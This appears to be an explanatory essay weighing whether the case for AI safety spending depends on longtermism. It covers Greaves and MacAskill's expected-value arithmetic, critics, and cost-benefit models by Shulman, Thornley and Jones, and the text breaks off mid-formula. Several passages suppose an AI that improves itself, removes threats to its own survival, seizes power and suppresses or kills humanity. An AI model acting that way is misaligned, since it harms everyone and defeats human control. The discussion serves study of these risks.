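# Longtermism and Existential Risk: Whether the Case for Acting on AI Risk Depends on Caring about the Far Future

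## What is longtermism, and how is the AI risk case built on it?

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. It took shape in the 2000s and 2010s, largely among philosophers at Oxford, and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to help others as much as possible with a given amount of money or time. If humanity lasts for even a small part of the time that the Earth stays habitable, nearly all the people who will ever live have not been born yet. Longtermists therefore worry about events that would cut the future short or permanently spoil it. Advanced artificial intelligence has been near the top of their concerns since the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the subject.

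A person can fear AI without accepting longtermism, because AI might kill people who are alive now. To see what the longtermist argument adds to that fear, we need to look at its terms and arithmetic.

### The terms

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the probability of such an event. Extinction is one example, but Bostrom's definition, which Jecker, Atuire and colleagues quote in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, also includes outcomes in which intelligent life survives but is permanently limited in what it can become. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would qualify, even if it killed no one. It would also be a case of lock-in, a state of the world that persists for a very long time.

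Longtermism is the view that our decisions should give real weight to people in the far future. A longtermist planning a nuclear waste site, for example, would give real weight to the people who might dig there in ten thousand years. Strong longtermism is the further claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. A strong longtermist government with a billion dollars to spend would choose between malaria prevention and AI safety mainly by comparing their effects more than a century from now.

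Much of the dispute stems from two views about population. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so two centuries with ten billion happy people in each are better than one such century. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On this view, if everyone alive freely chose to have no children, and nobody was worse off for it, the resulting extinction would not be a loss.

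### Greaves and MacAskill's argument

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill give the fullest statement of the case in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They ask how a society should spend money that it may put toward any cause. They compare the most good the money can do for the next hundred years or so with the most it can do for all the time after that. They measure both by expected value, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. At first, they also assume the total view.

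Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for the near future. Handing out nets in malarial regions saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They treat this as a rough upper limit on near-term good, while granting that some more speculative project might beat it. They then need only one way of helping the far future that does many times more good per dollar.

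The argument begins with how many people could live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill use scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, who multiplies the number of centuries civilisation lasts by the number of lives per century. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, there will be 10,000 centuries with ten billion lives each, or 10^14 future lives. Settling the Solar System gives 10^27, and a Milky Way full of conscious digital minds gives 10^45. Because these numbers are so far apart, the largest scenarios dominate the average even for someone who thinks them very improbable. A 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10^32 lives to that average. Pessimism affects the average much less, since a 50% chance of no future people only halves it.

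Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 expected lives as their main estimate and say that any reasonable estimate is at least that high. Because some readers will not want remote scenarios to determine the result, they also run the argument with 10^18 and 10^14. Assigning a one-in-a-billion probability to the Solar System scenario, and none to anything larger, is enough to reach 10^18. The 10^14 estimate leaves out space settlement and digital minds. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reaches 10^14 differently, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives per century.

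A vast future is irrelevant to a decision that cannot change it, and the effects of most actions do seem to fade. Greaves and MacAskill call this worry the washing-out hypothesis, and they accept it for many choices. For the important ones, they appeal to persistent states, which are conditions that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. Suppose the world is in neither of two such states but may soon settle into one, and one is much better than the other. If something we do now shifts the odds, the effect will last as long as the state does. Extinction is the obvious example, because humanity will not evolve a second time.

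Their other case is rule by a superintelligent AI, which could come about in two ways. In the first, an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities, then gathers resources, removes threats to its survival, and kills or permanently suppresses humanity. In the second, an authoritarian state builds such a system first, uses it to dominate the world, and hands power to an AI that shares the ruler's goals. In either case, the AI could watch every part of society and copy itself as easily as we copy software, and it would not age, so nothing guarantees that its rule would ever end.

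Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century. They suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1% of that risk, an absolute reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. A donation of $100 is a ten-millionth of the billion, so it would reduce the risk by one in a trillion. With 10^14 future lives at stake, that is 100 lives saved in expectation, 4,000 times what the bednets achieve.

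The 2021 paper contains similar sums for pandemics and asteroids:

| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

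In the right-hand column, only AI does better than the nets. Anyone who is doubtful about galactic futures but still wants to be a strong longtermist therefore depends heavily on the AI estimate, which has the weakest evidence. The asteroid figures draw on sky surveys and cost estimates, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI. Their 0.1% is at least cautious, since the expert judgments they cite run from 1% to 10%, with a median of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers. But their claim that a billion dollars averts 1% of catastrophes rests on their own judgment rather than a survey.

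### Where the argument would fail

Greaves and MacAskill give estimates under which their argument would fail. If there will be 10^14 future people, the chance of AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, while $100 spent on bednets saves 25 times as many. They consider this combination unreasonable but admit that the matter is contentious. The result requires both low estimates. With the lower chance of catastrophe alone, $100 spent on AI safety still saves one life, and with the lower effectiveness alone it saves 0.1, four times the bednet figure.

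The argument is far more vulnerable to pure time preference, which means giving wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate "near-essential" and concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, the next million years count for about as much as one undiscounted century, so the 10^14 lives shrink to 10^10 and the AI estimate drops from 100 lives per $100 to 0.01, below the figure for bed nets. In defence of a zero rate, they cite a near-consensus among moral philosophers. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists on discounting, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

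Another objection is that the argument is fanatical, meaning that it gives up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They reply that the chances are not that small for a society. People wear seat belts and cycle helmets against risks of one in a million, and if $1 billion reduces the risk by one in 100,000, that is well above the chances people already act on. The reply is weaker for a single donor, as they acknowledge. At the same rate, $10,000 buys a reduction of one in ten billion, and hardly anyone acts on odds like that in ordinary life.

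The comparison also depends on how much was already being spent when it was made. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, they knew of one major foundation with advanced AI as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on it. They are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney likewise conclude in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is correct.

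Greaves and MacAskill get from what is best to what people ought to do by adding a premise. It says that people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly minor and no serious moral constraint rules it out. They also maintain that the AI part of the case, unlike the extinction part, holds on most views of population ethics.

The paper is now the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), an open-access volume from Oxford University Press. The chapter keeps the paper's main arguments. Piotr Wygnanski's *Longtermism*, a response to the volume, cites the chapter for the comparison of humanity with a reckless teenager, the fanaticism problem, and the point that people accept large sacrifices in wartime.

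### What We Owe the Future

PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, lists MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as the other canonical defence of longtermism. MacAskill wrote it for general readers and defends a weaker claim in it, that improving the long-run future is one of the most important moral tasks people face today, which allows that other tasks may be equally important.

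The case for longtermism has three premises: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives go better. To support the first, MacAskill imagines a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a child will later cut herself on the pieces, it makes no difference whether that happens next week or in a hundred years. He claims only that future people matter significantly, not that everyone deserves equal weight. People may care more about those close to them, and they may owe something extra to contemporaries who have benefited them. The second premise does not require unusual assumptions. If the population stays at today's size and humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, eighty trillion people are still to come, about ten thousand for each person now alive.

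His example for the third premise is clean energy. Burning fossil fuels changes the climate for many thousands of years, but it also pollutes the air, which by his figures causes about 3.6 million early deaths a year. He thinks the health benefits alone justify a rapid switch. A longtermist and someone who cares only about people alive today can therefore support the same policy for different reasons. The open question is how far this is also true for AI.

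MacAskill divides the ways of helping the future into two kinds: ensuring that civilisation survives, by preventing extinction or a collapse without recovery, and improving its course if it does survive. He discusses AI mainly under the second, in a chapter on the lock-in of values. He worries that advanced AI could let a dictator or a machine impose its values indefinitely. For him, an AI takeover differs from an asteroid strike because a civilisation of some kind carries on afterwards, and its worth depends on what the new rulers care about. This is a peculiarly longtermist way to sort the cases, since the two events are much the same for the people whom a takeover would kill.

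### MacAskill's later position

Since then MacAskill has moved further from survival as the main goal. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, separates "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we avoid it. In an illustration close to his own views, the chance of survival is 80%, but a surviving civilisation can expect only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising the chance of survival to 100% would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Leaving it at 80% but raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 100% would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

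The ratio compares the sizes of the two problems, not how much a dollar or a year of work achieves on either. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that people may not be able to do much to improve flourishing, and he concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. The projects he finds promising still mostly concern AI: preventing a small group from using it to seize power, giving AI systems good and reflective values, and deciding what rights digital beings should have. But he no longer classes all AI work as improving the future's course, because he now groups a misaligned takeover with extinction, among the outcomes with roughly zero value.

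This shift moves longtermism away from the concerns of non-longtermists. MacAskill himself says that special obligations to the present generation generally favour work on survival. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, a participant suggested that preventing extinction will attract a broader coalition than changing the long-run trajectory, and MacAskill agreed.

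### The charge that AI risk is a longtermist project

Several critics think concern about AI risk depends on longtermism. AlgorithmWatch's critical guide, *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), treats longtermism as one of the ideas behind such narratives. The guide defines it as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so that a change in the probability of extinction matters more than building a hospital. This definition describes strong longtermism, so it fits the 2021 paper but not the 2022 book.

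Jecker and colleagues, who work mostly in bioethics, write that "AI doomsayers" often support their claims with longtermism and effective altruism. They argue that biased algorithms, misinformation and lost creative work seem trivial when compared with the end of humanity, and that investors end up paying philosophers to study remote threats. They would start instead with the power of the large technology companies and the communities that AI already harms. If they are right that extinction draws attention away from these problems, then any discussion of extinction has this drawback, whichever moral theory the speaker holds.

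Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broadest accusation. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as a bundle of overlapping ideologies. In the paper behind DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They infer that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" gives cover to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they want researchers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope instead.

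Torres also advises readers to "look under the hood" whenever someone mentions existential risk from AI. The advice makes some sense for Bostrom's definition, because a loss of "potential" depends on a view of what the future ought to contain. It makes much less sense for someone who means that everyone might die. Gebru has still applied the label to such people. People of Color in Tech (2023) reported her saying that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had fully aligned himself with the bundle. Her reasons were that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited Bostrom and others like him. But Bengio could accept Bostrom's account of how a machine might escape human control without accepting his view of what future generations are worth.

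## Is the danger to people alive today enough to justify large spending on AI safety?

Someone who fears rogue AI, as Bengio does, can argue for spending on AI safety without giving future generations any weight. This present-people argument has four premises:

- Advanced AI may well arrive within the lifetime of most people now alive.
- There is a real chance that it will kill most or all of them.
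- Money spent on safety research and policy would lower that chance.
- The lower risk is worth more to people alive today than the money is.

If all of these are true, governments should spend the money, and even voters who don't care about the far future have reason to agree. The case for large spending depends as much on what the money can achieve as on how soon AI will come and how dangerous it will be, but public debate is mostly about timing and danger.

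### Alexander's case and MacAskill's reply

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) urged effective altruists to stop introducing AI risk through longtermism. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those odds, he wrote, AI with the wrong goals might kill anyone under about fifty, along with everyone they know. A listener who first hears about distant descendants will dispute whether they matter, or whether anyone can foresee effects that far off, and may never consider whether the danger is real. Alexander also thought longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree in practice, because most of the projects longtermists fund aim to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years.

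A pseudonymous AI safety worker complained in the same year about people calling AI safety a longtermist cause, and estimated the personal danger. He combined Cotra's forecast with a 7.9% chance of catastrophe once artificial general intelligence exists. For a 23-year-old man in Britain, this gave a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within 30 years, compared with 5.3% from natural causes. A reader pointed out that the calculation slightly overstated AI deaths because it included some people who would already have died of something else. The writer also conceded that one person's work changes the risk too little to be worthwhile on selfish grounds. The argument is usually about government spending because everyone has a reason to want the work done, but hardly anyone has a selfish reason to do it.

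MacAskill replied to Alexander that a sane world would do far more about catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. He still preferred to promote longtermism, because he thinks people should argue for their goals and not for the means that currently serve them. Someone who takes up AI safety out of fear for their own life might drop it if progress slowed and the danger seemed distant. They might overlook the risk of an AI that obeys its makers but locks in bad values. They might even decide that the benefits to themselves are worth the risk and push for faster development. These are reasons to doubt that a coalition built on fear of death would last, but they are not evidence against the premises of the argument.

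### Recent public appeals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) state their thesis entirely in terms of people now living. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A reader who believes this doesn't need a theory of population ethics. They also don't need a careful cost-benefit analysis, because Yudkowsky and Soares regard death as the default outcome and want to prevent anyone from building the system at all.

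*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more restrained. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It argues that this is needed because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which systems might improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them. It does not mention deaths or future generations. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. More than 1,200 people had signed by the day after publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive.

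### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley turn the argument into the kind of calculation American agencies already make for road safety and pollution. These agencies use the value of a statistical life, the sum a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay to reduce small risks, or from the extra wages for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

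Shulman and Thornley consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They suppose that a package of precautions would cut the chance of such a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Because there are fewer than nine billion people, an American's chance of dying in one would be at least 5 in 9. Across 330 million Americans, the package would therefore save about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

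Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost now and receives the whole benefit in ten years. They discount the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate that federal guidance prescribes, which reduces it to $646 billion. They estimate the cost at under $400 billion. Discounting at this high rate only halves the benefit because the lives at stake are so close in time, whereas even a modest rate would defeat Greaves and MacAskill's argument, which depends on the far future. About 80% of the discounted benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package's benefit exceeds its cost even if nobody else counts.

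Most of these inputs are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. But the result also depends on how a government values life. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, which is closer to the standards health economists use, the original cut of 0.1 points is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

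The package covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and AI accounts for very little of the money:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Federal pandemic preparedness | $176.4 billion |
| Monitoring of water for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing nuclear risk | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

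These items add up to $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. AI accounts for only about 3% of the total, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing, or fail one even if the AI spending was worth far more than it cost.

If lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion spent on AI safety alone breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley rely on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk from AI is 10% over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1% per decade, and the spending would have to remove only about 0.15% of it to break even. If the risk this decade is 0.1%, the spending would have to remove 1.5% of it, and if the risk is 0.01%, 15%.

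Ord doubted that the full package would pass such a test. In a forum discussion of the chapter, he pointed out that Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and he thought it valued each life at about a fifth as much. The same package would therefore fail there by a factor of about 25. Even in America, some parts of the package may fail if the whole only just passes, and governments tend to distrust estimates this speculative. Shulman and Thornley replied that each part would probably pass with more reasonable inputs, and that countries could share the cost. They also added the more favourable calculation to the chapter.

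Ord's point about averages is a good reason to cost the AI work separately, and in his British example the AI work is easier to justify than the whole package. If Britain alone paid the $10 billion, it would break even by cutting the risk by about 0.04 percentage points, or 4% of a 1% risk. That is much harder to achieve than a cut of one part in 700, but it isn't absurd.

### What voters would accept

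Shulman and Thornley want governments to use this calculation partly because they think the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots". It holds that the absence of future generations would be so great a loss that even a minuscule cut in existential risk is worth an enormous sacrifice. A government that followed this argument might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and it would lose the support of most of its citizens.

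Ord rejected this too, arguing that a person can believe everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits to what a state may demand of its citizens. Many people already care equally about foreigners while accepting such limits. He suggested a long-term spending target of about 1% of world output. Shulman and Thornley agreed that some longtermist arguments do not go too far, but replied that a government cannot use those arguments to decide how much risk reduction a billion dollars must buy.

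Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. The best projects would pass either test, and each further project would have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and a 10% chance that an escape leads to existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, and then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. The example explains why returns diminish, but they have not measured how quickly this happens for AI. Ord thinks the gap between the two policies is wider than they claim, because he expects ordinary cost-benefit analysis to justify a smaller package.

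The main exception is refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save very few of the people alive today, so they do badly in a standard cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley would base their funding on what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each per year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

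### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) arrives at far larger sums. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to cut economic activity by roughly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. At the $10 million per life that US agencies commonly use, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

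In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. They care only about themselves. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk itself, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first sets *η* to 0.01, *δ* to 1% and *V* to 180, which he considers low values. They imply spending about 1.8% of GDP a year.

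For his main results, he assumes that the risk arrives in ten years and is 1% if nobody spends anything. Money can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The optimum is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. It changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
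| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, optimal spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% or if the money is five times less effective. Jones told Gilson (2026) that even a 1% chance of doom, not just a 90% chance, justifies large expenditure. Gilson puts Jones's minimum, 1% of American GDP, at more than $310 billion a year.

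These results are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. GDP per head is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In the baseline, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost. The mismatch seems to arise because Jones measures the value of life in single years of consumption, but spending as a share of ten years' income.

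With both in the same units, the first dollars spent in the baseline return only about 40 cents each, so people who care only about themselves should spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile for them when the risk reaches about 2.5%. It is also worthwhile at a 1% risk if people also care about one future generation, since that triples the return. The simulation results have the same problem, so they are weak evidence for spending 8% of GDP, or even 1%. Covid-19 still supports the simpler point that people will pay a great deal to avoid a 1% chance of death if the money does reduce that chance.

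### How large and how near is the danger?

The estimates of risk come mostly from judgment. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published in 2024 by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. These estimates are well above the 2.5% at which spending starts to be worthwhile in Jones's model, though they are not limited to the next ten years. They may also be unreliable, since Shulman and Thornley note that small changes in wording changed researchers' answers implausibly in an earlier survey.

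Some critics reject the premise. When Anthropic employees said that the kinds of AI they are building could kill billions of people within a few years, Cal Newport responded in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI.

Older forecasts of AI progress now look slow. Ord's 10% assumed only an even chance of human-level AI by 2120, and a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite put the even-odds date at 2059. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that the leading labs are very close to AI that exceeds even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. If he is right, it is a mistake to spread Ord's 10% evenly over a century. If half of it falls in the next ten years, the risk for the decade is 5% instead of 1%, and safety work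 is worth about five times as much, provided it can produce results in time.

However, Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimate as the chance of an event that kills at least five billion people. His estimate covers every existential catastrophe, including those in which people survive under permanent machine rule. If half of all AI catastrophes would leave most people alive, the deaths they count are only half as likely as they assume.

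### What would the money achieve?

The effect of spending is even less certain than the risk. Shulman and Thornley judge that the whole package of precautions would have at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, but they give no separate estimate for AI.

Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points. At that rate, $10 billion would reduce it by 0.01 points, more than six times the reduction needed to break even. Jones's baseline implies that the same spending would reduce it by only about 0.0001 points, far too little to break even. The two assumptions differ by a factor of about 90, and neither comes from a measurement. Jones's assumption has to cover spending on the scale of a whole economy, so it may understate what the first few billion dollars would do. Shulman and Thornley think the early gains should be cheap, because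 the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic AI risk. But they base that figure on an estimate for 2020, and some of the cheapest work may have been done since then.

Whether the spending is justified therefore depends heavily on the size of the budget. Assuming a 1% risk this decade and Shulman and Thornley's cautious value for each life, $10 billion of government spending on AI safety is worth more than it costs if it removes 1/700 of the risk. Spending 1% of American GDP, or about $3.1 trillion over the decade, would have to remove nearly half.

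## What does counting future generations add to the case?

A programme can be worth its cost without being the best use of the money. At the break-even point in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, American spending on AI safety costs about $81,000 for each life it saves worldwide, assuming the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. A government that values each American life at millions of dollars would accept that price. But a donor who cares equally about people everywhere could save a life with bednets for a few thousand dollars, so AI safety would have to do far better than break even to be that donor's best option.

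### AI safety and bednets, counting only present lives

Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $12,500. They put the cost of saving a life with bednets at $4,000, so AI safety spending is about a third as cost-effective. If we also count 10^14 future lives, it is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets.

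That result depends on the deliberately low 0.1% they assume for the chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 5%, the median in the survey they cite, and $1 billion still averts 1% of it, the money saves four million present lives at $250 each. Effective altruists who did the same calculation reached similar figures. One of them assumed a 10% risk and that spending $100 million a year for thirty years would remove 1% of it, and arrived at $375 per life. Such estimates are fragile. His figure for preventing pandemics fell from about $104,000 per life to $1,000 only because he guessed that his source was too cautious by a factor of a hundred.

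These prices apply to early spending. Over the coming decades, funders may spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on existential risk, and a new donation comes on top of that total. One effective altruist guesses that returns at that point are 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion. This fits the common assumption that each doubling of total research spending removes about the same amount of risk. The return on the next dollar would then fall tenfold when the total rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, and a hundredfold when it reaches $100 billion. Saving a life would cost $2,500 to $25,000 instead of $250. AI safety might be an exception, because researchers don't yet agree on what would work, and the cheap early successes may not exist or may still be to come.

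The cost of the alternative has changed too. *Our Top Charities*, a donor guide from the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the average cost per life saved in 2022–2024 at $5,500 for nets and $3,500 to $4,500 for the three other programmes it recommends. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert 67,000 deaths at about $4,100 each. But this grant is an unusually good opportunity, rated at 16 times GiveWell's benchmark when the minimum for funding is 6 times. At that minimum, it takes about $11,000 to do as much good as averting one death through the grant, which is close to the cautious $12,500 for AI.

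Nets also tend to save younger people. African children under five account for about 70% of malaria deaths, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. A child who survives malaria may have sixty years left, and the average person alive today perhaps forty, so nets look better if we count years of life instead of lives. Timing matters more than age. The nets go out between 2027 and 2029, whereas Greaves and MacAskill's catastrophe could come at any point in the next hundred years. If it is equally likely in every decade, on average roughly half of the people now alive will have died of something else before it happens, and the survivors will be old, which would at least double the $12,500. If the danger falls mostly within the next ten years, the correction is small.

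If we count only present people, AI safety could therefore be many times better than bednets or several times worse. The value of bednets is much less uncertain. The middle half of GiveWell's estimates for the Congo grant runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times its benchmark, a factor of about four, while the estimates for AI differ by a factor of a hundred. The AI estimates are enough to make AI safety a serious candidate for a donor's money, but not enough to put it first.

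Strictly refusing to count anyone who doesn't yet exist would also upset other priorities. Farmed chickens live between forty days and two years, so most of the hens that benefit from a ban on cages have not hatched when campaigners begin work. Few people who donate to such campaigns would see this as a reason to stop giving.

### Catastrophes that people survive

The arithmetic so far has assumed that everyone dies. *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism*, a forum post, argues that extinction is the only existential risk that people who aren't longtermists can readily justify working on. The other existential risks it lists are the lock-in of bad values, an irreversible loss of technology, and any event that stops civilisation from reaching technological maturity. These events count as existential because they damage humanity's long-term potential, so the category is of no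 use to someone who gives the long term no weight.

Readers replied that most of these events would be dreadful for people alive today. A collapse of technology would bring hunger and disease within months. An AI that seizes power to impose its values poses much the same technical problem as one that kills everybody, so the same research may help with both. Another reader thought this reply failed to address priorities, because many problems harm people alive today and compete for the same money, and a permanent collapse becomes a much higher priority only when someone counts the centuries after it.

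Suppose one AI-backed dictatorship falls after eighty years and another lasts a million. The two are equally bad for nearly everyone alive today, so the present-people argument gives almost the same reason to prevent either. To a longtermist, the second is thousands of times worse. This difference affects what people should work on. A safeguard that guaranteed any such regime would end after eighty years would be worth almost nothing to people alive today, but a longtermist might value it more than a safeguard that made the regime somewhat less likely to arise.

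A lock-in might even be good for people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI or a dictator with large projects would want a large workforce, which might consist almost entirely of AI systems, and that such systems could be conscious and have moral status. A ruler could keep today's citizens comfortable while later generations of workers suffered, and the present-people argument gives no reason to prevent that.

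Greaves and MacAskill use these cases to answer critics who reject the total view. On a person-affecting view, extinction is in itself at worst neutral. But if a large population will exist whether or not an AI takes over, a takeover would still affect how well those lives go. On most theories of population ethics, better lives are an improvement when the number of people stays roughly the same. The argument also holds if the future will contain more suffering than happiness. Preventing extinction would then do harm, but making a long-lasting civilisation less bad would still do good.

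"Narrow" person-affecting views do not support this argument. A lock-in would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations an entirely different set of people would be alive. Narrow views do not compare two outcomes with different people in them, because no individual is better off in one than in the other. By the same reasoning, a government that left future citizens a poisoned country would not wrong them if its policies had also changed who was born. Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible and prefer "wide" views, which match the people in one outcome with people in the other and compare them pair by pair. On those views, a world of miserable workers is worse than a world of happy ones, even if the workers are different people.

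The argument works only for catastrophes that leave someone to benefit. If an AI kills humanity and runs the world with machines that feel nothing, the result is an extinction under a person-affecting view, and only the people killed count. The argument also still requires caring about the far future. It lets a longtermist give up the claim that extra happy lives make the world better, but the million-year dictatorship is much worse than the eighty-year one only if the people born in its later centuries matter now.

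### How much is the future worth?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully and that extra lives add value. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that counting future lives may still add far less to the case than longtermists think, because a civilisation that faces a high risk of extinction this century will probably face further risk in the next.

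His simplest model gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same chance of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. Surviving the present century secures that century as well, for a total of five. An action that removes a small amount of risk *d* this century, and leaves later risks alone, is therefore worth

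*d* × *v* / *r*

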